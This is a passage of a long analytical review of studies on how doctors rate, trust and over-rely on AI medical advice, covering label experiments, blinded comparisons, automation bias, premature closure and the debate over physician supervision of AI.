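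If the oncologists were simply looking harder, they should have picked the better plan more often, but they did so less often. The figures also allow a rough count of the two kinds of mistake. Berlin said that the machine's plan was better in about 80% of cases in both phases. If $h$ is the share of the remaining cases in which oncologists correctly chose the human plan, then

$$0.85 = 0.8 \times 0.92 + 0.2h \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.72 = 0.8 \times 0.71 + 0.2h$$

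for the simulation and for real treatment. The solutions are about 57% and 76%. Per 100 patients, the oncologists wrongly chose the machine's plan about nine times in the simulation and five times in real treatment. They wrongly rejected it about six times in the simulation and 23 times in real treatment. Their caution thus avoided about four mistakes and caused about 17. The estimate of four is very uncertain, because the human plan was better for only about ten patients in each phase.

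Compliance with guidelines may not capture everything that matters to a patient. Neha Vapiwala, a radiation oncologist who was not involved, told Bassett that a doctor who has seen how similar patients fared may have good reason to depart from a plan that looks perfect on paper. Some of the mistakes may also have been trivial. Thomas Purdie, the senior researcher, says in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021) that physicians seemed to return to the kind of plan they had used before when the two plans were of comparable quality. That looks like status quo bias, but it does little harm if the plans are nearly equal.

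The study also can't show that the stakes caused the change. The two phases involved different patients, and seven oncologists took part in the simulation compared with nine in the second phase. Two of the nine accounted for most of the preference for human plans. If all nine had equal caseloads, and those two never chose the machine's plan while the other seven still chose it 83% of the time, the overall figure would be 65%, close to the actual 61%. The drop may therefore reflect those two oncologists' preferences more than a tendency across the profession. Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* quotes the researchers as blaming mainly a change in physicians' perception and preference, which is compatible with either explanation.

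The four oncologists in *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation* also disagreed. They found 90% to 95% of the AI plans acceptable, but two of them almost never preferred the AI plans to manual ones, while the other two often did. With so few raters, changing one can reverse the overall result.

The reluctance in Toronto did not last. Berlin reported in 2022 that the hospital had since prepared both kinds of plan for more than 100 further patients, and that oncologists had chosen the machine's plan for about 80% of them. The doctors may have become less cautious as the system proved itself, or they may merely have got used to it.

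In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 420 US primary care physicians to use an imaginary AI tool with hypothetical patients for either a higher-risk decision (prescribing an antidepressant) or a lower-risk one (referring a patient for an ADHD assessment). Neither the type of decision nor more information about the tool significantly affected the main outcomes, which were the physicians' confidence and how effective they thought the tool was.

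In exploratory analyses, physicians who faced the prescribing decision trusted the tool's consistency less and relied more on their own examination. The differences were about 0.2 points on five-point scales, with p-values around 0.03. Because the survey included many other questions, these could easily be chance findings. The two decisions also differed in more than risk, and neither affected a real patient. A cleaner test would have doctors score identical plans after telling a random half of them that their scores will decide a patient's treatment. For that statement to be true, a hospital would have to let that half's scores determine real care.

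## Scores for AI and human advice, with and without labels

Telling a doctor that an AI wrote a treatment plan can unfairly lower the plan's score, although this isn't framing in the strict sense. In experiments that changed only the label, radiologists and psychiatrists gave lower scores to advice they believed came from an AI, while other doctors showed no clear difference. Algorithm aversion among doctors therefore seems to be real but far from universal. When experts don't know who wrote the advice, neither human nor AI advice consistently scores higher.

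### Two questions that are easy to mix up

The average score for a piece of advice has three parts, leaving noise aside:

score = quality + reaction to the text + reaction to the label

The reaction to the text includes any bias about the wording or the recommended treatment. In a blinded comparison there is no label, so the gap between AI and human advice is

$$(q_{\text{AI}} - q_{\text{human}}) + (t_{\text{AI}} - t_{\text{human}}),$$

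where $q$ is quality and $t$ is the reaction to the text. The gap alone can't separate the two, which is why Sengupta and Panda's experiment left open whether the dermatologists were biased.

In a label experiment, all the doctors read the same text, but the researchers randomly tell some of them that an AI wrote it and others that a person did. Only a label experiment isolates the effect of the source, because the text and its quality are the same for both groups. It doesn't show whether the AI's advice is any good, and it can't detect a general bias against unconventional plans, because an unfamiliar treatment is just as unfamiliar under either label.

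Real advice from people and from AI usually differs in content, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the source. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes how researchers can avoid this problem by either deceiving participants about the source or choosing human advisers whose recommendations match the AI's. It also presents data from an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which laypeople changed their minds by similar amounts whether the advice was labeled "human" or "AI".

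Many evaluations mix the two questions by telling doctors that the advice they are rating came from AI. In *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema*, 67 doctors and therapists rated treatment advice that they knew ChatGPT had written. The researchers acknowledge that novelty could have raised the scores or scepticism lowered them. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* similarly criticises a study of virtual urgent care because the physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded. Researchers cannot correct such scores afterwards because they don't know whether knowing the source raised or lowered them.

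### When experts don't know the author

In the best-known early comparison, Ayers and colleagues (2023) had medical professionals compare ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions with answers that doctors had posted on an online forum. According to *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, the professionals preferred the AI's answers and found them better and more empathetic. The result was important at the time, but doctors' quick replies to strangers online are easy to improve on.

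Later comparisons suggest that the result depends on who the AI is compared with. The same article cites work by Singhal and colleagues in which raters preferred an AI's answers to those of generalist physicians but not specialists. On questions about sleep, professionals rated ChatGPT more empathetic than sleep specialists but found the specialists' answers more helpful.

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested doctors with AI help rather than AI alone. Nine general cardiologists wrote assessments of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease, based on the patients' test results. For each patient, one cardiologist had help from AMIE, a Google system based on a language model, and another did not. A specialist in these diseases then compared the two assessments without knowing which one was AI-assisted. The specialists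 preferred the AI-assisted assessment for 50 patients (46.7%) and the unassisted one for 35 (32.7%), and rated the other 22 as ties.

The published p-value of 0.02 for this preference overstates the evidence. Both percentages come from the same 107 choices, and a vote for one assessment could not also go to the other, but the p-value matches a one-sided test that treats the percentages as coming from separate groups of patients. If the specialists had no real preference, the 85 votes that were not ties would split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 35 would happen about 13% of the time.

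The specialists' separate judgements of each assessment are better evidence. The specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the AI-assisted assessments and 24.3% of those done without AI (p = 0.033), and missing content in 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively (p = 0.002). These tests do account for the pairing.

The specialists' comments suggest that they liked the AI-assisted assessments partly for including modern tests and advanced treatments, though they also complained of excessive detail and overreach. Sengupta and Panda suspect the opposite of their dermatologists. But a cardiologist had already decided which of AMIE's suggestions to keep, and may have dropped the strangest ones. AMIE's developers had also refined it on nine cases, using feedback from specialists at the same centre who did not take part in the rating. Its advice may therefore have seemed quite conventional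 to the raters, even if it was new to a general cardiologist.

### An intensive care study with two answers

*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (Kokita, Haruna and colleagues, 2026) included answers by AI alone. The texts were replies to questions from critically ill patients or their families in three invented intensive care cases, not treatment plans. For each of 15 questions, 30 doctors and nurses scored three replies: one written by a physician, one written by ChatGPT (running GPT-5) and one drafted by ChatGPT and revised by a physician. The raters did not know which was which.

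The revised drafts scored highest in every analysis. Their median score for medical validity was 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for physicians alone and 3.5 for ChatGPT alone. But whether ChatGPT really scored lower than the physicians depends on the method.

| Analysis | What it compares | ChatGPT alone against physicians alone |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | The rank order of each rater's three averages | No significant difference (p = 0.210) |
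| Mixed model | All 1,350 individual scores | ChatGPT 0.17 points lower (95% interval 0.08 to 0.26) |
| Exploratory model | Whether each score was at least 4 | Odds of a high score 0.63 times as large for ChatGPT |

The main analysis can miss a small difference because it uses only the order of the averages, not how far apart they are. The mixed model can overstate the evidence because it adjusts for harsh raters and hard questions, but not for a particular reply being unusually good or bad. The regression in the dermatology study may have overstated the evidence for the same reason. The raters probably did score these 15 ChatGPT replies slightly lower, but it is much less certain that they would do the same with another 15.

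The raters also agreed poorly about medical validity. The ICC for a single rater was 0.116. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over $k$ raters:

$$\frac{k \times \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1) \times \text{ICC}}$$

The reliability of the average rating is about 0.80 with 30 raters, but would be only 0.28 with three. None of the raters specialized in intensive care, so even a reliable average would reflect what doctors and nurses from other fields think of an intensive care explanation.

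Raters who found a reply more empathetic also tended to score it as more medically valid. A one-point rise in empathy was associated with a rise in validity of 0.29 points for the physicians' replies and 0.38 for ChatGPT's. Some replies may have been better in both respects, but a warm tone may also have made the medical advice seem more valid.

Kokita and colleagues did not check whether raters had guessed which replies were ChatGPT's. If many had, the comparison would include some of the label effect that blinding is supposed to remove.

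### When only the label changes

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran a label experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist. No doctor saw both labels, so none could compare the two sources directly.

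Radiologists scored the advice 0.53 points lower when it had the AI label (p = 0.001), about half the 1.00 points they took off when the advice was wrong. The other doctors scored AI-labelled advice 0.22 points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.165).

Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists showed algorithm aversion. But the difference between the radiologists and the other doctors is 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.22, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.16. The other doctors may have had a weaker aversion, or even an equally strong one.

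The radiologists gave AI-labelled advice lower scores, but the label had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group. Both groups often followed wrong advice, whether it was labelled as coming from AI or a human. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in scores was too small to change decisions, or that the scores didn't reflect what the radiologists thought. The estimates are so imprecise that the odds of a correct diagnosis could have been about twice as high under one label as under the other. Even so, it is doubtful that a low score for AI-labelled advice predicts whether a doctor will ignore it.

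### A penalty for correct advice

An experiment in Canada, published in 2023, recruited 83 psychiatrists, most of them still in training, and 74 completed it. They read notes from four visits by a fictional patient with depression, each with a summary and a treatment recommendation. Some believed that an AI had produced the summaries and recommendations, and others believed that the patient's own psychiatrist had. The recommendations agreed with clinical guidelines for only two of the visits. One of the incorrect recommendations was to lower the dose of a drug that was working.

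The table gives the average ratings of the recommendations on a five-point scale.

| Recommendation | Labelled as the psychiatrist's | Labelled as AI's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.61 | 3.13 | 0.48 (p = 0.003) |
| Incorrect | 1.86 | 1.75 | 0.11 (p = 0.486) |

The AI label significantly lowered ratings only for correct recommendations, although the researchers had expected it to raise ratings, if anything. The evidence that the label affects correct and incorrect advice differently is weaker than it appears from the table, because a direct test of that difference gave a p-value of 0.079. Ratings of incorrect recommendations also had little room to fall, since the scale starts at 1. Good and bad summaries each lost about 0.4 points under the AI label.

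Correct recommendations scored 1.75 points higher than incorrect ones when labelled as human advice, but only 1.38 points higher when labelled as AI advice. If this pattern is real, the AI label makes it harder for developers to use the ratings to tell an AI's good advice from its bad advice.

Some of the penalty may have been reasonable. The human adviser in this experiment was the patient's own psychiatrist, who had met her and might know things missing from the notes, so a reader could sensibly give that advice more credit than advice based only on the file. A psychiatrist who had never met the patient would have been a fairer comparison.

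### When is it reasonable to discount AI advice?

A doctor who has good reason to think AI makes more mistakes than people should trust its advice less and score it lower. How much the label should affect her score depends on how well she can judge the advice herself.

Suppose an X-ray has two possible diagnoses. A doctor believes that radiologists are right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, and her own reading is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent. The table shows how confident she should be that the advice is right.

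| Her own reading | Advice from a radiologist | Advice from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the advice | 99% | 97% |
| Disagrees with the advice | 50% | 31% |

The label matters a good deal when the doctor disagrees with the advice but hardly at all when she agrees. If the psychiatrists had reasoned this way and had mostly recognised the correct recommendations as correct, the AI label should have lowered the scores for those recommendations very little, but it lowered them by half a point.

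However, an average of 3.61 out of 5 suggests that many psychiatrists had doubts about the correct recommendations even under the human label, and an uncertain reader has more reason to consider the source. The incorrect recommendations may have been so plainly wrong that the label made no difference. The researchers suspect that psychiatrists used the label as a heuristic until something in the advice made them look more closely. If so, algorithm aversion would do the most harm to advice that looks acceptable at first glance. The label might matter less for an unconventional plan that makes a doctor check the evidence, though her other biases could still affect how she rates it.

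### Two studies that found no penalty

A randomised study of internal medicine faculty, reported in October 2026, found no sign of algorithm aversion. According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), the doctors rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought the source was AI or a human. Their ratings and decisions were consistent, unlike those in the X-ray experiment.

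Average scores can be similar even if the label slightly lowers them. In the psychiatry experiment, the standard error of the label's effect was 0.16 points, so a measured difference of zero would still be compatible with a true penalty of about 0.3 points. Ruling out a penalty of 0.1 points would take roughly ten times as many doctors.

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) also found similar scores with and without blinding, but the study does not isolate the effect of the label. In the first stage, physicians put 25 real clinical dilemmas to three AI systems and rated the answers, knowing their source. In the second, the same physicians rated answers from either an AI or a person without knowing which. Median scores on a five-point scale were about the same in both stages (p = 0.90).

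Besides the label, the answers also differed between the stages, and the physicians had used the AI themselves only in the first stage. If the physicians marked down AI answers because of their source but enjoyed working with the systems, the two effects could have cancelled out. Medians on a five-point scale are also too coarse to show a penalty as small as the one in the psychiatry experiment.

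In the same study, physicians' satisfaction did not depend on how resistant they were to change. This is mild evidence against status quo bias, though the study did not select answers for being unconventional. Satisfaction also did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature an answer cited. Ben Shitrit and colleagues conclude that satisfaction alone may not be a reliable way to validate such tools. They worked with MedINT, a company that sells human-checked answers and could gain from doubts about unchecked ones, but their conclusion follows from the data.

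### Why the results conflict

The blinded comparisons conflict partly because they tested the AI on different tasks. ChatGPT's replies scored higher than doctors' forum replies, AMIE helped general cardiologists, and ChatGPT alone did no better than intensive care physicians at explaining their own field. An AI that scores above a generalist and below a specialist may be between them in quality, without any bias in the ratings.

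The label experiments are harder to reconcile, because differences in quality can't explain them. The table compares the four groups of doctors.

| Raters | Year | Advice | In the raters' own field? | Effect of the AI label on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 2021 | Chest X-ray diagnosis | Yes | 0.53 points lower |
| Internal and emergency medicine doctors | 2021 | Chest X-ray diagnosis | Only partly | 0.22 points lower, not significant |
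| Psychiatrists | 2023 | Depression treatment | Yes | 0.48 points lower if correct |
| Internal medicine faculty | 2026 | Specialist consultation | Probably not | None apparent |

Expertise is the explanation that best fits this pattern. The two groups that clearly marked down AI advice were judging work in their own field, while the other two were reading advice they would normally get from another specialist. Doctors who need help may care less about who gives it. Years of experience seem to matter less than field, since the psychiatry experiment found little evidence that longer practice changed the ratings. But this explanation is based on only four groups, and the difference between the two groups in the X-ray experiment could be due to chance.

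The passage of time is another plausible explanation. In 2021 few doctors had used a language model, and an "AI system" for reading X-rays might have reminded them of a product that had disappointed them. By 2026 language models were in wide use, and familiarity could have removed the penalty, as it may have done with the radiotherapy plans in Toronto. The passage of time can't explain why the effect looked weaker among non-radiologists in 2021, though that difference may not be real.

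There are too few experiments to separate the effects of specialty and task. Psychiatrists may distrust AI more than internists do, or doctors may distrust it more when choosing an antidepressant than when reading a consultation. The human labels also differed, ranging from an experienced radiologist to the patient's own psychiatrist. Finding out which factor matters would require giving today's radiologists and internists the same two tasks with the same labels.

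### Rating a colleague who uses AI

Doctors can value an AI's advice yet think less of a colleague who relies on it. Haiyang Yang and colleagues asked clinicians to rate a fictional physician's clinical skill on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 when the physician used no AI, 4.99 when the physician used it to check a decision, and 3.79 when it was the main tool for making the decision. The clinicians also accepted that AI could help improve accuracy, according to Medical Economics (2025).

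The lower skill ratings don't necessarily show algorithm aversion, because a physician who lets an AI make most of a decision gives little evidence of their own skill. A teacher might likewise trust a calculator's answers but doubt the arithmetic of a pupil who uses it for everything. The drop of almost a point for a physician who only checks a decision with AI is harder to defend, because checking one's work is usually a good habit. Raters may have taken it as a sign of low confidence.

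The penalty could still affect how doctors treat AI advice. A doctor who expects colleagues to think less of her for following an AI may avoid doing so openly, even if she would score its plan highly in an anonymous study. Her ratings would then favour AI more than her practice does, whereas radiologists in the X-ray experiment gave AI-labelled advice lower scores but followed it just as readily.

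### Would doctors hold back a better AI?

If experts distrust good advice from machines, putting them in charge of an AI could make its decisions worse. Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made this argument in *JAMA* in August 2026, in an essay titled *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Based on the detailed account in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the argument runs roughly as follows:

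- AI already outperforms physicians at several cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and recommending treatment.
- When AI alone is better than people alone, a person who checks its work tends to make the results worse.
- Physicians will overrule good advice because of algorithm aversion, and will lose their own skills as they come to depend on AI.
- So AI working alone may soon provide better care than AI under a physician's supervision, at least for some tasks.

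The claim about checking comes mainly from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing people with AI improved results when the people alone did better than the AI alone, and worsened results when the AI alone did better. The essay also says that about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Two of the essay's authors have a financial interest in its conclusion: Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai Health and OpenAI.

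Supervision can become harmful even if doctors have no distrust of AI. Let $a$ be the share of cases the AI gets right, $c$ the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and $w$ the share of its correct answers that she replaces with wrong ones. The accuracy of the two together is

$$a - wa + c(1 - a).$$

Suppose a doctor corrects half of the AI's errors but changes 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she raises accuracy to 86%. If it is right 95% of the time, she lowers accuracy to about 93%, because there are few errors to correct and many correct answers to spoil. She starts to do harm once the AI is right more than about 91% of the time. Algorithm aversion would lower that threshold by leading her to reject more correct answers, but ordinary mistakes are enough to create it.

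There is little evidence in medicine that distrust itself causes harm. Gaube and colleagues found no sign that the radiologists who gave AI-labelled advice lower scores followed it any less. The internal medicine faculty adopted advice from both sources equally often. The ear study by Yi and colleagues gives the essay more support, because its clinicians would have done better to accept all the AI's diagnoses, but it can't show whether distrust was why they didn't.

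Neither of the blinded studies from 2026 contradicts the essay. In the intensive care study, physicians' revisions raised the medical validity of ChatGPT's drafts by about 0.6 points in the mixed model. But ChatGPT alone was no better than the physicians in that study, and the meta-analysis also found that people help when the AI is no better than they are. O'Sullivan and colleagues compared cardiologists with and without AMIE but did not include AMIE's own assessments, so their trial can't show whether cardiologists using AMIE did worse than AMIE alone.

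The case that AI is already better rests partly on doctors' ratings. The essay cites 159 simulated consultations in which physicians judged AMIE favourably 97% of the time on drawing out the patient's complaints, compared with 50% for human physicians. Such ratings can consistently support the claim that doctors misjudge AI if the raters didn't know which consultations were the AI's. The essay also cites results measured against firmer standards. OpenAI's o3 put the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while physicians who reviewed 302 of them did so in 15.9%. In a trial with real patients who had type 2 diabetes, those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days with standard care. The trial measured a result of treatment, though dosing insulin is a much narrower task than planning care for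 a patient with several illnesses.

### The American Medical Association's objection

The American Medical Association rejects the essay's conclusion and calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress its supporting role. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone would want a language model to treat their chest pain in an emergency room (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). In EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, he adds that medicine is more than a collection of tasks.

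Whyte's question about chest pain concerns what patients want and doesn't answer the claim that supervision lowers accuracy. Emergency care also involves physical procedures, which the essay leaves to people. His point about tasks is stronger. An AI could outperform doctors at each of five tasks and still leave nobody to notice that a patient is frightened or to take responsibility when the plan fails. This is a reason to keep doctors involved in care, but it doesn't show that they should be able to overrule every recommendation. The AMA also has an interest, because it represents the profession whose role is in dispute.

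Humans will continue to supervise medical AI for now, whichever side is right. The medical information service epocrates points out that US payment rules have no category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability are based on having a human supervisor.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji raises a more serious objection to the essay, that better decisions on paper may not make patients healthier. He cites a trial in Kenya in which AI improved the process of care but did not reduce treatment failure. The essay concedes that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) says the same of research in the field generally. Ranji's objection applies equally to doctors' ratings, because a rater can see whether a plan includes the right tests and a suitable drug, but not whether the patient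 will take the drug.

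## Premature closure

Premature closure means settling on a judgement before weighing the relevant information. A doctor scoring an AI treatment plan might see one unfamiliar drug and reject the plan without reading the reasons given for it. Or she might see a fluent answer with citations and approve it without checking them. Experiments show that doctors sometimes follow wrong AI advice, even after training in how to evaluate it. They rarely show that the doctors reached a judgement too soon, because few researchers record what doctors read or for how long.

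### When stopping early is a mistake

Suppose a dermatologist is scoring a plan for severe psoriasis. The second sentence recommends a drug she has never prescribed. The last two summarise a trial of the drug and explain why the usual treatments are unsafe for this patient. She could respond in several ways:

- Premature closure: she gives the plan a 3 as soon as she reads the drug's name and never considers the trial.
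- Anchoring: she reads everything, but her score stays too close to her first impression.
- Confirmation bias: she reads everything, but looks harder for faults in the trial because she already doubts the drug.
- Justified stop: she knows that the drug causes birth defects and that the patient is pregnant, so nothing in the remaining sentences could save the plan.

A dermatologist who had stopped at the drug's name would have given the same score if the trial had gone the other way. With anchoring or confirmation bias, the trial's result would still affect her score somewhat.

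Whether a stop is justified depends on whether the unread part could change the judgement. Suppose the drug's name leaves the dermatologist thinking that the plan has a probability $p$ of being good. Suppose also that 80% of good plans come with a favourable trial, and so do 10% of bad ones. After she reads a favourable trial, the probability should rise to

$$\frac{0.8p}{0.8p + 0.1(1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 30%, a favourable trial raises it to 77%, enough to change her decision from rejecting the plan to accepting it. She would be right 70% of the time if she rejected such plans without reading the trial and 87% of the time if she read it first. If $p$ is 10%, a favourable trial raises it only to 47%. She would still reject the plan, so she loses no accuracy by skipping the trial. The break-even value of $p$ is about 11%.

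Stopping early can distort a score out of 10 without changing an accept-or-reject verdict. Even in the second case, the favourable trial should raise the doctor's score from 1 to 4.7 if she scores plans by their chance of being good.

### From diagnosis to rating

Most research on premature closure concerns diagnosis. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber et al., 2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors identified through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the errors, and premature closure was the most common single cause. Lack of knowledge was uncommon, which suggests that many of the doctors could have found the right diagnosis if they had kept looking.

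But the study included only errors, so it can't show how often doctors stop just as early and are right. The reviewers also knew that each diagnosis had been wrong, and Zwaan and colleagues found that people see more biases in a case when they think it ended badly. Almost any wrong diagnosis can look like premature closure afterwards, since the doctor must have stopped before reaching the correct one. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* also lists premature closure among the most common errors, but notes that a lack of diagnostic skill may sometimes cause it. A doctor who misreads a scan, for instance, has less reason to keep looking.

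Premature closure should be easier to avoid in rating than in diagnosis, because a rater doesn't have to think of the alternatives herself and only has to keep an open mind about whether the finished plan in front of her is good. But raters are often in a hurry. The median time in the study by Feng and colleagues was 127 seconds, which is enough to read about 500 words at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute, with no time left to open a source.

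### Automation bias

Premature closure in favour of an AI overlaps with automation bias. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to disregard contradictory information, or not to search for it, after accepting an automated answer as correct. Only the failure to search is premature closure, but both failures lead to over-reliance, which means giving the AI more weight than its accuracy justifies.

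*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. The review's clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

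| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops combine two effects, because a wrong suggestion both misleads the radiologist and deprives her of a correct one. To measure only the harm from being misled, researchers also need to know how doctors perform without AI.

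Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, gave clinicians written cases with an AI's predictions. Compared with baseline, standard predictions with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Explaining the biased predictions did not prevent this loss of accuracy. The 457 clinicians were diagnosing acute respiratory failure, and the explanations showed which areas of the chest X-ray the AI had used, according to the physician Azra Bihorac in *When you work with intelligent machines* (2026).

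Training does not seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

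Physicians whose AI advice contained planted errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Three of the six cases contained errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. The effect was probably larger among physicians who read the bad advice, because consulting it was optional and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

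Bihorac describes one of the cases, in which a 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerves and muscles. The altered recommendation was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and it cited a muscle test result that appeared nowhere in the case. A physician could have noticed the missing test by comparing the advice with the case. Physicians who accepted the advice might have skipped that comparison, which would be premature closure, or might have noticed the discrepancy and trusted the AI anyway, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

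Every physician in the trial took the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of the AI's help rather than harm from its advice.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to get physicians to reconsider AI recommendations. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained three planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

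If a red traffic light prompted physicians to recheck the case and they then found the mistake, they had probably stopped too early the first time. But they may instead have deferred to the light, which was also AI advice. A light that was sometimes wrong would help separate the two explanations, because physicians who rechecked the case would sometimes overrule the light.

### Does it matter who goes first?

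If doctors tend to settle on the first answer they see, showing them the AI's answer first should help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if physicians see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Of the 70 US physicians in the trial, 27 saw the analysis from a customised version of GPT-4 before answering each written case. The other 43 answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

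| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing AI | 75% |
| Physicians who went first, after seeing AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders was 3.0 points and could easily be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

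Because the AI was better than the physicians, one would expect that advantage whether they simply settled on its answer or weighed it carefully and found it convincing. Researchers therefore can't distinguish premature closure from good judgement in a trial where the AI is usually right.

The results for physicians who wrote down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's analysis are some evidence against a strong form of premature closure. After they saw the analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen of these physicians never discussed a case with the AI beyond the required step, and all 14 still changed something in their answers, although the instructions did ask them to decide whether to revise.

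Physicians who saw the AI's output first spent an average of 631 seconds on each case, compared with 688 for those who answered before seeing it. But the second group had to answer, read the output and answer again, so the shorter time doesn't show that the first group skipped anything.

Bihorac also describes an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues in which an AI became progressively less reliable as 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds. Recording their own judgement first did not improve the physicians' overall accuracy.

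### Wrong suggestions in dermatology

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, varied whether 153 primary care physicians gave their first diagnosis before or after seeing an AI's suggestion. Each physician looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three diagnoses for each. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Physicians who diagnosed first could revise their answers after seeing the suggestion. The others saw the suggestion first, then reconsidered with it hidden, so that both groups made two rounds of decisions.

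Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI first led to worse results when the AI was wrong, but their detailed results for physicians only weakly support this. After the second round, overall accuracy differed by only 2 percentage points between the two orders, well within chance (p = 0.572). Wrong suggestions also had almost no effect on physicians' final accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of resilience.

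Wrong AI suggestions may have done limited harm because the task was so hard. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was correct for only 11.5% of the images, so there were few correct answers for a wrong suggestion to change. An experiment with easier images might have found more harm.

The evidence for an effect of order comes mainly from a count of "deferential" physicians, those who were right only on images where the AI was right. When the AI's suggestion came with an explanation from a language model, showing the suggestion first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points. The experiment divided 153 physicians among eight groups, about 19 in each, so 19 points is about four people. Physicians can also be counted as deferential because they lack skill. If the AI is wrong on two or three of the 12 images, a physician who ignores it and gets 11.5% of images right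 has a 69% to 78% chance of getting none of those two or three right, and would then usually count as deferential.

The same researchers found a clearer effect in 623 members of the public distinguishing melanoma from harmless moles. Wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points when the AI gave only its prediction and by 21.1 points when a language model explained it. *Augmentation or erosion* considers it plausible that fluent text worsens automation bias, but none of the studies it found tested this directly. The melanoma result supports the idea for laypeople. The physicians showed no such pattern, though the difficulty of their task could have hidden it.

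### An AI that repeats the doctor

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI did not form its opinion independently when the physician went first. Its instructions were to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, which were part of the same message. The researchers compared the AI's supposedly independent analysis with the physicians' initial answers in 29 cases from each group. (For the group that saw the AI first, they used the answers of physicians in the other group as the comparison.)

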